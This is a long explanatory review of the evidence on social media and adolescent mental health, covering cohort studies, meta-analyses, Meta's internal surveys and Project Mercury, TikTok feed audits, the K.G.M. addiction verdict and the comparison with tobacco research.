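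Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook accounts for 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. Its arrival raised the share affected by about 3 percentage points, and the share rose by about 12 points over the whole period. The calculation assumes that use and harm stayed constant after 2005 and that harm does not accumulate, which their own results cast doubt on. Nearly all students had Facebook by 2006, so a constant effect would have appeared by then. Social media could explain a rise after 2012 only if it had become more harmful, reached younger people or done damage that took years to show.

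### Other explanations for the trend

**Differences between countries.** Haidt and Rausch note that the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and that loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 between 2012 and 2018. A worldwide cause would fit this better than, say, an American school policy. However, low life satisfaction is not a mental illness, and among boys life satisfaction fell significantly in only 33 of the 47. In South Korea, where smartphones are also common, life satisfaction rose. The effect of social media may depend on family life and culture, as Haidt and Rausch could reply, but then the international pattern is weaker evidence that social media is the cause, because almost any pattern would fit.

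Recorded illness can rise because the questions or codes used to record it have changed. The student health survey changed the wording of its question on severe depression in 2008, causing a clear break in the figures, and the 12-point rise depends on how Braghieri and colleagues adjusted for it. Felton, who worked on a study of emergency visits for self-harm, notes that the rise remained substantial after researchers allowed for changes in coding. Changes in recording may therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it, and they cannot easily explain a rise in suicides.

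**Economic causes.** Felton accepts that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers' mental health. Teenage suicide in the United States began to rise around 2008, during the financial crisis and before most teenagers had smartphones. But American unemployment fell for most of the 2010s while teenagers' mental health got worse, so the recession can explain the later trend only if it had delayed effects on children who grew up in it. The suicide rate for all ages also rose, from 10.7 to 14.1 per 100,000 between 2001 and 2021 according to Du and Renault, which suggests that some causes had little to do with adolescence or the apps teenagers use.

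Each of these rival explanations could account for only part of the trend and still reduce the part that social media explains. Causes can also work together. If teenagers already had fewer places to meet, moving their friendships online might have hurt them more, and there would be no single correct way to divide the blame between the two. Felton knows of no formal method for dividing a national trend among its causes, so researchers have to try to rule out the alternatives one by one.

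Future changes will be easier to study because researchers can decide in advance what to measure. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is one such change, and it amounts to a national experiment. But younger teenagers there will still live among older ones who use the platforms, a problem Felton notes with age limits in general.

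## Surveys and long-term studies of young people

Most of the trials recruited adults, and most of the natural experiments compared towns or colleges without recording who used which app. Surveys fill part of this gap by asking thousands of teenagers about their social media use and symptoms. Some surveys question the same teenagers for years, which is the most direct way to look for harm that develops slowly. But researchers don't assign the teenagers to use social media more or less, so they have to work out from the answers whether use came before the symptoms and whether something else caused both.

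In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, reviewed this research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. It concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population, but it did not rule out harm to some young people. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, list the report among reviews that relied heavily on cross-sectional data, which come from questioning each person only once. Since the report, researchers have published several large studies that follow the same children over time.

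### Snapshots and cohorts

*Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* includes 163 individual studies from 2020 to 2024, of which 107 are cross-sectional and 37 are longitudinal, meaning they follow the same people over time. A cross-sectional survey can show that heavy users are more depressed than light users at one moment. It is a poor test of harm that develops slowly, because a 15-year-old who has spent three hours a day on TikTok since the age of 11 gives the same answer as one who reached three hours last month.

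*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the English city of Bradford, and used the link between screen time and symptoms to predict how daily time limits would change the number of pupils with serious symptoms. The prediction is right only if screen time causes the symptoms and cutting it reverses them, and a single survey cannot test either assumption.

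One main obstacle is reverse causation, in which unhappiness leads to heavy use. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 3,340 British people aged 11 to 19, including clinical assessments. Those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media than those without one, but either the condition or the heavier use could have caused the other.

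A cohort study follows a group of people over time, so it can show whether use or depression came first, but that order does not prove that one caused the other. Suppose the correlation between use and depression is 0.15 today, and the correlation between depression this year and depression next year is 0.6. Today's use will then have a correlation of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 with next year's depression even if use has no effect, because the heavy users were already more depressed. Researchers can remove this correlation by adjusting for symptoms at the start, which amounts to comparing children who began equally depressed. Only about a fifth of the results that Teague and colleagues collected had this adjustment.

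Adjusting for depression at the start of a study can also hide harm that builds up slowly. If three years of heavy use have already made a 15-year-old depressed, a study that begins at 15 and adjusts for depression at that age will treat that depression as part of the starting point.

Poor measurement of use is the other main obstacle. Most studies ask teenagers to estimate their hours, and many of them guess badly. If the mistakes are random, then

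observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and actual hours

If reported hours had a correlation of 0.5 with actual hours, a true correlation of 0.18 would appear as 0.09. But the errors may not be random. If depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their hours, a survey will find a link between reported use and depression even if actual use is unrelated to depression.

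### What 153 long-term studies found

Teague and colleagues combined 153 longitudinal studies of digital media and people aged 18 or under, covering 115 separate cohorts. The table gives their results for social media.

| Outcome | Correlation with social media use | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic internet use | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Substance use | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
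| Internalising problems, such as sadness and worry | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Self-injurious thoughts and behaviour | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Positive development, such as self-esteem and resilience | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Academic achievement | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Self-perception | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |

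A correlation of 0.09 means that a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average tends to score 0.09 standard deviations above average for depression. If we split teenagers into heavier-using and lighter-using halves, about 53 in 100 heavier users would have above-average depression scores, compared with 47 in 100 lighter users. Teague and colleagues describe the links as similar in size to those for physical inactivity and unhealthy diets.

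The link with depression remained when the reviewers kept only the studies they rated as good. But the worked example above shows how a correlation of 0.09 could arise with no effect at all, and most of the results were not adjusted for earlier symptoms. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026), which collects scientists' comments for journalists, argued that the links were weak and that flaws in the review had probably exaggerated them. In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) also found only a very weak link between time on social media and anxiety or depression in their analysis of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24.

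Teague and colleagues found that the link with depression was weaker in longer studies. The estimate was 0.12 in studies with a follow-up of up to a year, 0.04 for one to three years and 0.03 for longer. This is some evidence against harm that builds up over time, since we might expect such harm to make the link larger in longer studies. But hours reported at 12 are a poor guide to hours at 16, so the link would also fade if use did lasting damage and people's use kept changing. The link with substance use did not fade, with estimates of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.18 for the same periods. Both comparisons rest on few studies.

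### Differences between children and changes within one child

A cohort study can compare children with one another or compare the same child across different years. For example, researchers might ask children to report their hours of use and measure their symptoms a year later.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's hours a day | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana's symptoms a year later | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
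| Ben's hours a day | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben's symptoms a year later | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If Ben uses social media twice as much as Ana but has the same average symptoms, there is no between-person link. There is still a within-person link if, whenever either child spends an hour more than his or her own average, that child's symptoms are a point higher the next year. A between-person link can also exist without a within-person one. If Ben scored 8 for symptoms every year and Ana 4, whatever their hours, the heavier user would be more depressed, but changes in use would not predict changes in symptoms.

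Within-person comparisons are useful because genes, family background and other fixed differences between people cannot explain why one person's symptoms worsen in a particular year. Bullying or parents' divorce still could, since either might increase both use and symptoms.

Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and colleagues found the pattern in the table among 11,876 American children. In *Social media use and depressive symptoms during early adolescence* (2025), they report that when children used social media more than their own average, they had more depressive symptoms the following year, but using it more than other children did was not linked to symptoms. According to UCSF's *Yes, social media might be making kids depressed* (2025), average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over three years, starting when the children were 9 or 10,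 and a rise in depressive symptoms did not predict more use later. Reverse causation is therefore an unlikely explanation for this result.

A larger study in Greater Manchester did not find such a link. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, researchers surveyed 25,600 pupils aged roughly 12 to 15 each autumn from 2021 to 2023. Pupils estimated their hours of use on a typical weekday and answered ten questions about difficulties such as worry, sadness and loneliness. Changes in use did not predict changes in these difficulties a year later, for boys or girls. Cheng and Humphrey (2026) conclude from their data, in *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause*, that the simple story of cause and effect is wrong.

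With so many pupils, the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though errors in the reported hours could have hidden a modest effect. In *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression*, Norwegian researchers assessed symptoms by interviewing a group of children and other people who knew them every two years from age 10 to 16, rather than relying on short questionnaires. They found no within-person link in either direction between anxiety or depression and how often the children posted, liked and commented.

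These null results are weaker evidence against slow harm than against harm within a year or two. Suppose Ben spends exactly four hours a day on TikTok for five years and becomes slightly more depressed each year. Because his use never varies, a within-person comparison cannot link it to his depression. It would detect the harm only if other children's use changed and their symptoms changed soon afterwards.

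### Compulsive use and depression

Hours of use may also be the wrong measure. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of problematic use that Nagata and colleagues published in *Pediatrics*. The researchers followed 11,279 adolescents for five years from an average age of 12. Those with a social media account rated six signs of addiction each year, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), and a parent or caregiver filled in a checklist of the adolescent's symptoms.

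In the middle teens, a rise in problematic use tended to come before a rise in depressive symptoms the next year, and vice versa. This happened mainly among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

Parents reported the symptoms and teenagers reported the use, so a gloomy teenager's way of answering questions cannot explain the link by itself. However, five yearly surveys give four year-to-year intervals. With two directions and two outcomes, that makes 16 possible links, even before separating girls and boys, and one or two could appear by chance.

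Two problems can worsen each other without spiralling. Suppose a 1 SD rise in problematic use raised depression by 0.05 SD a year later, and depression had an equally large effect on use. After two years, the original rise would have added 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 SD to problematic use through depression, which is almost nothing.

Links with suicidal behaviour look more alarming. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) grouped 4,285 young Americans by how their addictive use changed over three yearly surveys, from about the age of 12. Nearly a third had increasing addictive use of social media or mobile phones. Those whose addictive use of social media increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose use stayed low, and a group whose use was high and peaked had 2.39 times the risk. If 4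 in 100 of the low group showed suicidal behaviour, about 9 in 100 of the increasing group would.

Total screen time did not predict these outcomes, but Xiao and colleagues tested it only at the start, when the children were about 10. UCSF reported 7 minutes a day of social media use among children of that age in the same national cohort. The result therefore does not show that addiction matters and hours do not, as news coverage has taken it to. A fair test would compare how well hours and addictive use at ages 12, 13 and 14 predict these outcomes.

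The order of events is also uncertain. The data end with the third survey of addictive use, so the researchers could not track the teenagers' suicidal behaviour after it. Someone who became suicidal at 13 might have turned to a phone for relief and then appeared in the group with increasing use. *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth*, published by the lead researcher's institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, cautions that the study does not prove that addictive use causes the problems.

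All these American results, including the one on minutes of use, come from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which enrolled about 11,800 children at 21 sites between 2016 and 2018. They are different analyses of largely the same children, so they are not independent confirmations.

### When the questionnaire measures distress

Questionnaires about problematic social media use ask whether people use it to lift a bad mood, feel irritable or restless without it, and have failed to cut back. A depressed teenager may answer yes to all three largely because of the depression, which gives people more bad moods to escape and often makes them irritable and less able to keep to a plan.

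Suppose a girl answers 2 to all six questions and then becomes depressed because of trouble at home. Her use stays the same, but her answer about lifting a bad mood rises to 4 and the one about restlessness to 3, which raises her average score from 2 to 2.5. This is a large change, since the group average in the *Pediatrics* study stayed between 1.86 and 2.10, and a researcher would record it as a rise in addiction.

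Overlap of this kind probably inflates the links that surveys find, particularly when the same person answers both sets of questions at the same time. It cannot easily explain all the findings of the *Pediatrics* study, because a scale that simply measured distress should also have followed anxiety, which makes people restless too. Even so, a treatment that reduced a teenager's use might do little to lower a score that partly measured depression.

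### What teenagers do on the apps

Some researchers have moved from studying hours of use and addiction to studying what teenagers experience online. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) reports on a study by Brunborg and colleagues of more than 4,000 Norwegian adolescents with an average age of 14. Comparing oneself with others on social media was the strongest predictor, accounting for 20 to 26% of the variation in symptoms of generalised anxiety, social anxiety and depression. Hostility from others accounted for 3 to 6%, and passing time on the apps had no independent link to symptoms.

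An explained variation of 20 to 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.51, while the correlation of 0.09 between use and depression in the review by Teague and colleagues corresponds to an explained variation of less than 1%. Much of this gap may come from the method. The Norwegian researchers questioned the adolescents only once, and low self-worth is part of depression, so depressed teenagers would probably compare themselves unfavourably with others in any setting. The finding still agrees with the evidence from Facebook's arrival at colleges, where unfavourable comparison was the researchers' preferred explanation for the harm.

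*Negative social media-related experiences and lower general self-efficacy* describes a 2021 survey of 139,841 Norwegian adolescents, in which the link between time on social media and depressive symptoms was 0.09. Bad experiences on social media had links of up to 0.22, and allowing for them weakened the link with time. This could mean that time matters partly because it exposes people to bad experiences. But this survey was also cross-sectional, which is a common weakness of research that looks beyond hours. The review *Time Out* found 84 studies that used measures other than time, and 61 of them were cross-sectional.

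The effects of social media may also depend on the platform. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026) followed adolescents for 100 days and found negative effects from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, but positive effects or none from Snapchat and WhatsApp. People use the last two largely to message friends, while recommender systems choose much of what they see on the other three. This is consistent with feeds doing more harm than messaging, but the platforms differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also found that social media harmed one aspect of mental health while benefiting another in 13.6% of the adolescents.

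### Age, sex and existing illness

Teague and colleagues found a stronger link between social media and depression at ages 12 to 15 than at ages 6 to 11. Dolan also cites a 2022 analysis of more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21, in which heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction later, but only at certain ages, which differed between girls and boys. Together with the cycle in the middle teens, these findings support Haidt and Rausch's idea that adolescence includes sensitive periods, although the studies disagree on when those periods occur.

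The evidence that girls are more vulnerable is mixed. The broadband studies and the *Pediatrics* study suggest that they are, but the Manchester study found no greater effect in girls than in boys, and Teague and colleagues found few differences by sex. Which sex is more vulnerable may depend on the outcome measured. HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* (2026) covers another analysis by Nagata and colleagues, in which unusually high problematic use came before a rise in symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, particularly among boys. Studies that measure only depression could miss this kind of harm.

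Young people who already have a mental health condition may also be more vulnerable, and averages across schools would hide this. Fassi and colleagues found that these adolescents were less happy with the number of friends they had online. Such differences may help explain why social media affects them differently, but a single survey can't show whether social media makes their illness worse.

### Five years later

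Few studies have followed young people long enough to look directly for harm that develops slowly. Swedish researchers surveyed more than 5,500 pupils aged 15 and 16 in spring 2017 and contacted just over 3,000 of them again five years later, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026). Those who had spent more time on social media had slightly more symptoms of depression and anxiety as young adults. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, sex, socioeconomic status and physical activity.

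This is good evidence that hours of use at 15 do not have a large effect on mental health at 20. However, a study of 3,000 people would usually miss a correlation below about 0.05, and the average correlation with depression in the longest studies that Teague and colleagues reviewed was 0.03. Adjusting for symptoms at 15 also excludes from the estimate any harm that earlier use had already done.

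The Swedish teenagers reported their use only once, before TikTok launched outside China. A similar test of today's video feeds would need people who used them throughout adolescence, and the first of them are only now becoming adults.

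## Company documents, audits of live feeds and one court case

Researchers who survey teenagers rarely know what those teenagers saw on their phones, but the platforms log the posts they show. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also employed psychologists and other scientists to study how its users feel. Outsiders know about this work mainly through a leak in 2021 and lawsuits since then. Other researchers have examined live feeds, using test accounts or the feeds of volunteers.

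### What Meta's own surveys found

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal documents about Instagram and teenagers. The whistleblower Frances Haugen had copied thousands of screenshots while working for Facebook.

More came out in November 2025, when six American school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube filed *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Their lawyers had obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. These are the main surveys they cite:

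| Year | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 Facebook users in the US | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers | 37% often used Instagram without much awareness, and 28% had trouble controlling their use |
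| 2023 | 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Among teenagers on Instagram, nearly 40% reported low awareness and 20% low control |

The 12.5% figure comes from a strict definition. People had to report both guilt about their use or a lack of control over it, and damage to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, and both had to happen "very often" or "all the time". Meta's researchers had rewritten the questions since 2018 and added other countries, so the two percentages do not show that the problem had quadrupled. Still, the later survey suggests that 3.1%, which Meta published as an upper bound, was much too low. According to the school districts, Meta never published the 12.5%.

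In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), responded to press coverage by saying that problematic use is not the same as addiction. The two do differ, but Meta's surveys measured problematic use.

In the survey of 2,503 teenagers, 10% of those who had felt sad or depressed said the feeling started on Instagram. That figure is easy to misread as a share of all teenagers. If 30 in 100 teenagers had felt that way, it would be 3 in 100 of all teenagers. The figures also depend on teenagers knowing where a feeling began. After the leak, Facebook published annotated slides and wrote that the method could not support claims about cause. Facebook was right about this, but one of the researchers later testified that the annotations made it sound "like I was just guessing". Asking people what harms them is a reasonable way to find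 problems, although it is poor at measuring how large they are.

The 12-country survey provides the most evidence about feeds. Feeling out of control was associated with long total use, late-night use, watching one video after another, using notifications, and using Instagram's Explore and Reels, which consist mostly of recommended posts. However, people who struggle to stop may just use every part of the app more.

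### Project Mercury

Meta also ran an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury, which its researchers designed in late 2019. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. They would use surveys, the platforms' logs and data from participants' phones to measure well-being, political polarisation, news reading and social life.

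In a pilot to test the method, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, arguing that hostile news coverage had biased the participants' answers.

The school districts allege that Meta buried the result. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes (Reuters, *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram*, 2025).

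Meta's objection is partly fair, since participants' expectations can also affect the deactivation trials described earlier. But pilots are meant to find such problems so that researchers can fix them. The 2020 election trial reduced this problem through its choice of control group and still found a small benefit from leaving Facebook, so expectations probably do not explain everything. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also asked colleagues whether they could really attribute the whole effect to the media.

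The pilot adds little to the scientific evidence, because the school districts' lawyers give neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvements, and outside economists had already published similar results from 2018. It matters more for what it shows about the company's openness. In December 2020, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered no, which the school districts call a lie. The pilot was not specifically about teenage girls, so the answer may have been literally true of it. But Meta also had slides from 2019 in which its researchers wrote that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, and by answering only "no", the company kept that from the senators.

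The story has changed as people have retold it. In the first Reuters report, staff assured Clegg that the conclusions were valid. In a version published two days later in Carrier Management (2025), one staff member insisted that they were. In the school districts' brief, Clegg himself questions Meta's explanation. One employee's comparison with tobacco companies hiding their research became the most famous line in the case. The message begins "if the results are bad and we don't publish", so the employee may have written it before knowing the results.

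### The catalogue of 31 studies

After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduces a website where Haidt and colleagues have collected descriptions of 31 internal Meta studies carried out between 2018 and 2024. The catalogue is useful because the descriptions were scattered across legal filings, most of them hundreds of pages long. Haidt and colleagues conclude that Meta's findings agree closely with academic research and that social media is unsafe for adolescents.

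They are also campaigners, and the same article calls for governments to copy Australia's age limit. A larger problem is that, apart from the Haugen documents, most of the studies reached them through lawyers trying to prove harm, who had no reason to cite a study that found none. Thirty-one worrying studies would be stronger evidence if Meta had run 35 on the subject than if it had run 300.

The catalogue's 31 items are not all independent findings. One of its seven groups consists of Meta employees' reviews of academic papers, so the catalogue partly repeats the academic research it agrees with. The legal filing has a similar problem. It quotes a Meta employee's 2020 memo about an experiment in which a month away from Facebook improved well-being, and that experiment may well be the 2018 trial by outside economists.

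A review by Harvard's Shorenstein Center is a good alternative for the Haugen documents. It describes the studies' methods as well as their findings, and lists 70 recommendations they contain.

### What feeds show vulnerable people

Surveys do not show what a feed contains. To find out, researchers can create test accounts whose behaviour they control and keep fixed, or examine real people's feeds to see what users actually see.

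| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* | 30 new TikTok accounts, 8,727 videos, one week | Accounts that lingered on mental health videos against accounts that did not | About 45% of the feed was about mental health, against 11 to 20% |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 1.03 million TikTok videos, one month | 42 people with eating disorders against 49 healthy people | Far more harmful eating disorder videos for those who were ill |
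| Meta's Instagram study | 1,149 teenagers, three months of posts | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies because of Instagram against the rest | 10.5% of posts were close to eating disorder content, against 3.3% |

For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used software to run the accounts in January 2026. On the first day, each account searched either for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", or for help, such as "depression help". It then scrolled through 40 videos a day. Some accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than they needed to recognise them, some skipped them and lingered on everything else, and some watched every video for about seven seconds. None of them liked a video or followed anyone.

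Accounts that lingered on mental health videos received about 18 a day, while those that skipped them received about five. What an account had searched for made little difference to the total but changed the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful videos than supportive ones. Both groups received some harmful videos, including ones about suicide and self-harm.

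The researchers controlled the accounts' behaviour, so this is good evidence that lingering causes more such videos to appear. The number of harmful videos is less certain because a language model labelled them. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the model scored only about 65 out of 100 for identifying harmful ones, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Every account also began with a search about mental health or distress, so the study did not measure how many such videos an ordinary new user would see.

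The feeds of real people show a similar pattern. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for harmful videos about eating disorders, in participants' feeds, which averaged about 11,000 videos in the month. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) describes what appears to be the same study as finding "dramatically more" harmful eating disorder videos in the feeds of people with eating disorders. Studies like this are less common than they should be. According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, researchers most often analyse samples of videos, which shows what is on the platform but not who receives it.

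Meta's researchers, who could see the feeds directly, surveyed teenagers in the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. Besides the posts about bodies and eating, 27% of what the unhappiest group saw was mature, risky, violent or distressing, nearly twice the share for the others, according to Duan's summary on the news site cnyes. The posts did not break Instagram's rules. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) notes that the researchers stressed they had not shown that Instagram made anyone feel worse. Some teenagers may have looked for such posts.

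These studies support one half of the mood feedback described earlier, in which a feed gives people more of whatever they dwell on, including things that distress them. None of them tests whether the extra videos make people worse. A girl who already has anorexia will linger on dieting videos, and her feed will fill with them even if they do her no further harm. Still, a clinician would advise her to avoid them without waiting for a trial, and so would most parents. Age settings may offer little protection. The UCLA researchers cite an audit in which TikTok accounts registered to under-18s received harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult accounts.

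### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., whose first name is Kaley, was 20 when a jury in Los Angeles heard her case in early 2026. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial.

In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore blamed the platforms' design, especially infinite scroll and autoplay, which they said led to longer and less deliberate use. YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media. Meta argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

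Experts in a case like this usually have to answer two questions: whether a product can cause this kind of illness, and whether it did so in this person. Research of the kind covered so far bears on the first. The second depends on the plaintiff's own history, including what else was going on in her life and whether her symptoms followed her use. ABC News covers the lawyers' arguments but not the expert testimony, so readers can't judge from it how strong either side's medical evidence was.

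After a five-week trial, the jury found on 25 March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The day before, a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta in a case brought by the state.

Both companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, going by the dates in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

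Mike Masnick's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026) criticises the verdict on causal as well as legal grounds. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, and concludes that the content causes the harm and that design cannot be separated from content.

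The example shows that the features are harmless without something to watch, but they may still add to the harm when there is. Syringes make a difference to heroin users, even though a syringe filled with water is harmless. If design and content cause harm together, a jury can reasonably call the design a substantial factor, but no one can say how much of the harm each caused.

### One person and a population

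Doctors would call K.G.M.'s story a case report, an account of what happened to a single patient. Case reports can alert researchers to a danger, but they have no comparison group, so nobody can know how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram and YouTube. Civil courts also require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than scientists normally apply.

A simple formula shows how evidence about populations relates to one person. If people exposed to something are R times as likely to become ill as similar people who were not exposed, and the exposure is the reason for the difference, then

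share of illness among exposed people that is due to the exposure = (R − 1) / R

The share exceeds one half only when R is above 2. The table applies this to figures from the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, from research that the school districts' lawyers cite, and from Xiao and colleagues' study of addictive use.

| Exposure | Outcome | R | Share due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at a college | Depression | 1.08 | 7% |
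| Three to six hours of social media a day | Problems such as sadness and worry | 1.60 | 38% |
| More than six hours a day | Problems such as sadness and worry | 1.78 | 44% |
| Increasing addictive use of social media | Suicidal behaviour | 2.14 | 53% |

The last three figures come from studies that followed people without assigning their use, so the true shares are probably smaller. On these numbers alone, a depressed student chosen at random from one of the colleges would have a weak claim against Facebook. Her own history could strengthen it, for instance if she had been well until she began scrolling through the night. The formula counts only people who would not otherwise have become ill, so it leaves out those whose existing illness got worse. K.G.M. said this was part of what had happened to her.

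The jury could therefore be right about K.G.M. even if social media harms few people, or harms some and helps others so that the average effect is close to zero. A verdict for Meta would also not have shown that Instagram is safe. K.G.M. was not a randomly chosen user, because people sue when they believe something has hurt them. Appeal courts mostly review legal questions, so if the companies win on Section 230, the ruling will not be evidence about what happened to her.

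### What lawsuits reveal and what they hide

Without lawsuits, much of Meta's research would still be secret. But lawyers disclose documents in order to win, so they choose damaging sentences from enormous collections, which can make a company look more harmful than it is. Readers often cannot check the context. When Reuters reported on Project Mercury, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said Meta objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Company research also tends to focus on problems because its purpose is to fix them, as Facebook pointed out in its annotations.

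Uneven disclosure can also make some platforms look safer than they are. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M., so the jury never had to decide whether they had harmed her. Reuters found the allegations against the other companies in the school districts' case less detailed than those against Meta. The other companies may have done less harm, or they may have studied it less or written less down. TechSpot does report that Snap staff acknowledged in internal emails that Snapstreaks, a feature that rewards daily messaging, encouraged compulsive behaviour among teenagers.

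Employees who expect a leak may also become more careful. One Meta employee objected to the acronym MYST for the 2023 study of American teenagers because a catchy name would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. Each lawsuit built on internal research gives other companies a reason to do less of it, because a company that never asks its users whether they are unhappy has no embarrassing answers to hand over. Giving outside researchers regular access to the platforms' data would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer avoid awkward findings by not looking. According to After Babel, Meta lobbies against the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, an American bill that would require such access.

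## How far the comparison with tobacco holds

K.G.M.'s lawyers compared Meta and YouTube with cigarette makers. The main complaint in the California cases accuses social media companies of borrowing the cigarette industry's techniques and of understanding, as cigarette makers did, that "a child user today becomes an adult user tomorrow". Tews (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, quotes the complaint and calls the comparison flawed. To judge the comparison, we need to know how researchers proved, without a randomised trial, that smoking kills.

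### How researchers proved that smoking causes lung cancer

Doctors in England and Wales attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some experts put the rise down to better diagnosis, while others suspected smoking or the fumes from cars, factories and coal fires. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and matched each with a patient of the same sex and about the same age who did not have cancer.

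| | Lung cancer patients | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

Nearly every man smoked, so the percentages understate the difference. The men with lung cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, a ratio of about 324 to 1. The other men included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers, or 23 to 1. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an odds ratio of 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which here is how many times as likely smokers are as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. The estimate of 14 is rough because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers.

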